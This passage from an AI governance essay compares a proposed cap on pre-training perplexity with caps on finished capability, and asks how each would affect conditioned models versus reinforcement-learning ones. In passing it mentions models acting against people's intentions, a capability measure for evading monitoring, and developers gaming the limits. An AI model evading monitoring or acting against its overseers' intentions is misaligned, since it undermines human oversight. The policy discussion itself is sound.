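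Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three problems with a limit on loss alone. One is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Another is that developers could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never write the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

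Kaplan's third problem matters most for conditioning. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

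Perplexity measures the quality of the base distribution, which is all a conditioned design has to work with. Reinforcement learning adds selection pressure on top of it. A policy that limited only perplexity would freeze the predictor but let developers keep increasing that pressure. Developers who rely on conditioning could then improve only their prompts and filters, while competitors using reinforcement learning could continue to advance.

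If Pachocki is right that everything else only harnesses the predictor, a capability gap wouldn't matter much, because reinforcement learning would soon run out of the predictor's abilities to harness. His view is close to Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities. Kaplan's figures show that GPT-4o had a great deal left to harness. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound.

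Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when base-model perplexity stays fixed. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same base-model perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same rate applied to the leading companies, a year under the limit would bring about as much progress as six months without it. Ivanov is unsure that it would apply, especially once companies had no other way to improve. If it did, the limit would slow the strongest systems while widening their lead over conditioned ones.

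Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably go on to build smarter systems under the limit. They also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods and leave them unused, and that someone could steal these or use them all at once when the limit ended. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, as a first standard that people could extend. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo had warned of a similar weakness in AI laws almost two years earlier. His *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that laws in several countries assume that larger pretraining is the way to more capable AI, while companies were already turning to longer reasoning.

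Kaplan would track loss and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the numbers.

Kaplan doesn't mention conditioned designs, but a limit on finished capability would suit them much better than a limit on perplexity. Suppose the limit were 140 on the capability index. A conditioned model that scored 140 would be as capable as anything its competitors could legally use, even if reinforcement learning could have taken the same base model to 160. Its developer could also reach 140 by improving pretraining, which a perplexity limit would forbid. A conditioned model that reached only 130 would still be 10 points behind, because the limit removes only the part of the gap above 140. If conditioned models really are less inclined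 to evade monitors, a test for that behavior would give them a further advantage.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. At the rate of progress in *TasteVal*, research efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 during a wait of that length. The wait could give a conditioned design that is two or three months behind time to catch up with the newest model its competitors are allowed to use for AI research, but it would do little for one that is a year behind.

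Any of these rules could fail if one capable developer stayed outside the agreement, or if companies could game the limit. Companies' restraint so far has also been brief. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself. A conditioned design could catch up during a delay like that only if it were no more than six weeks behind.
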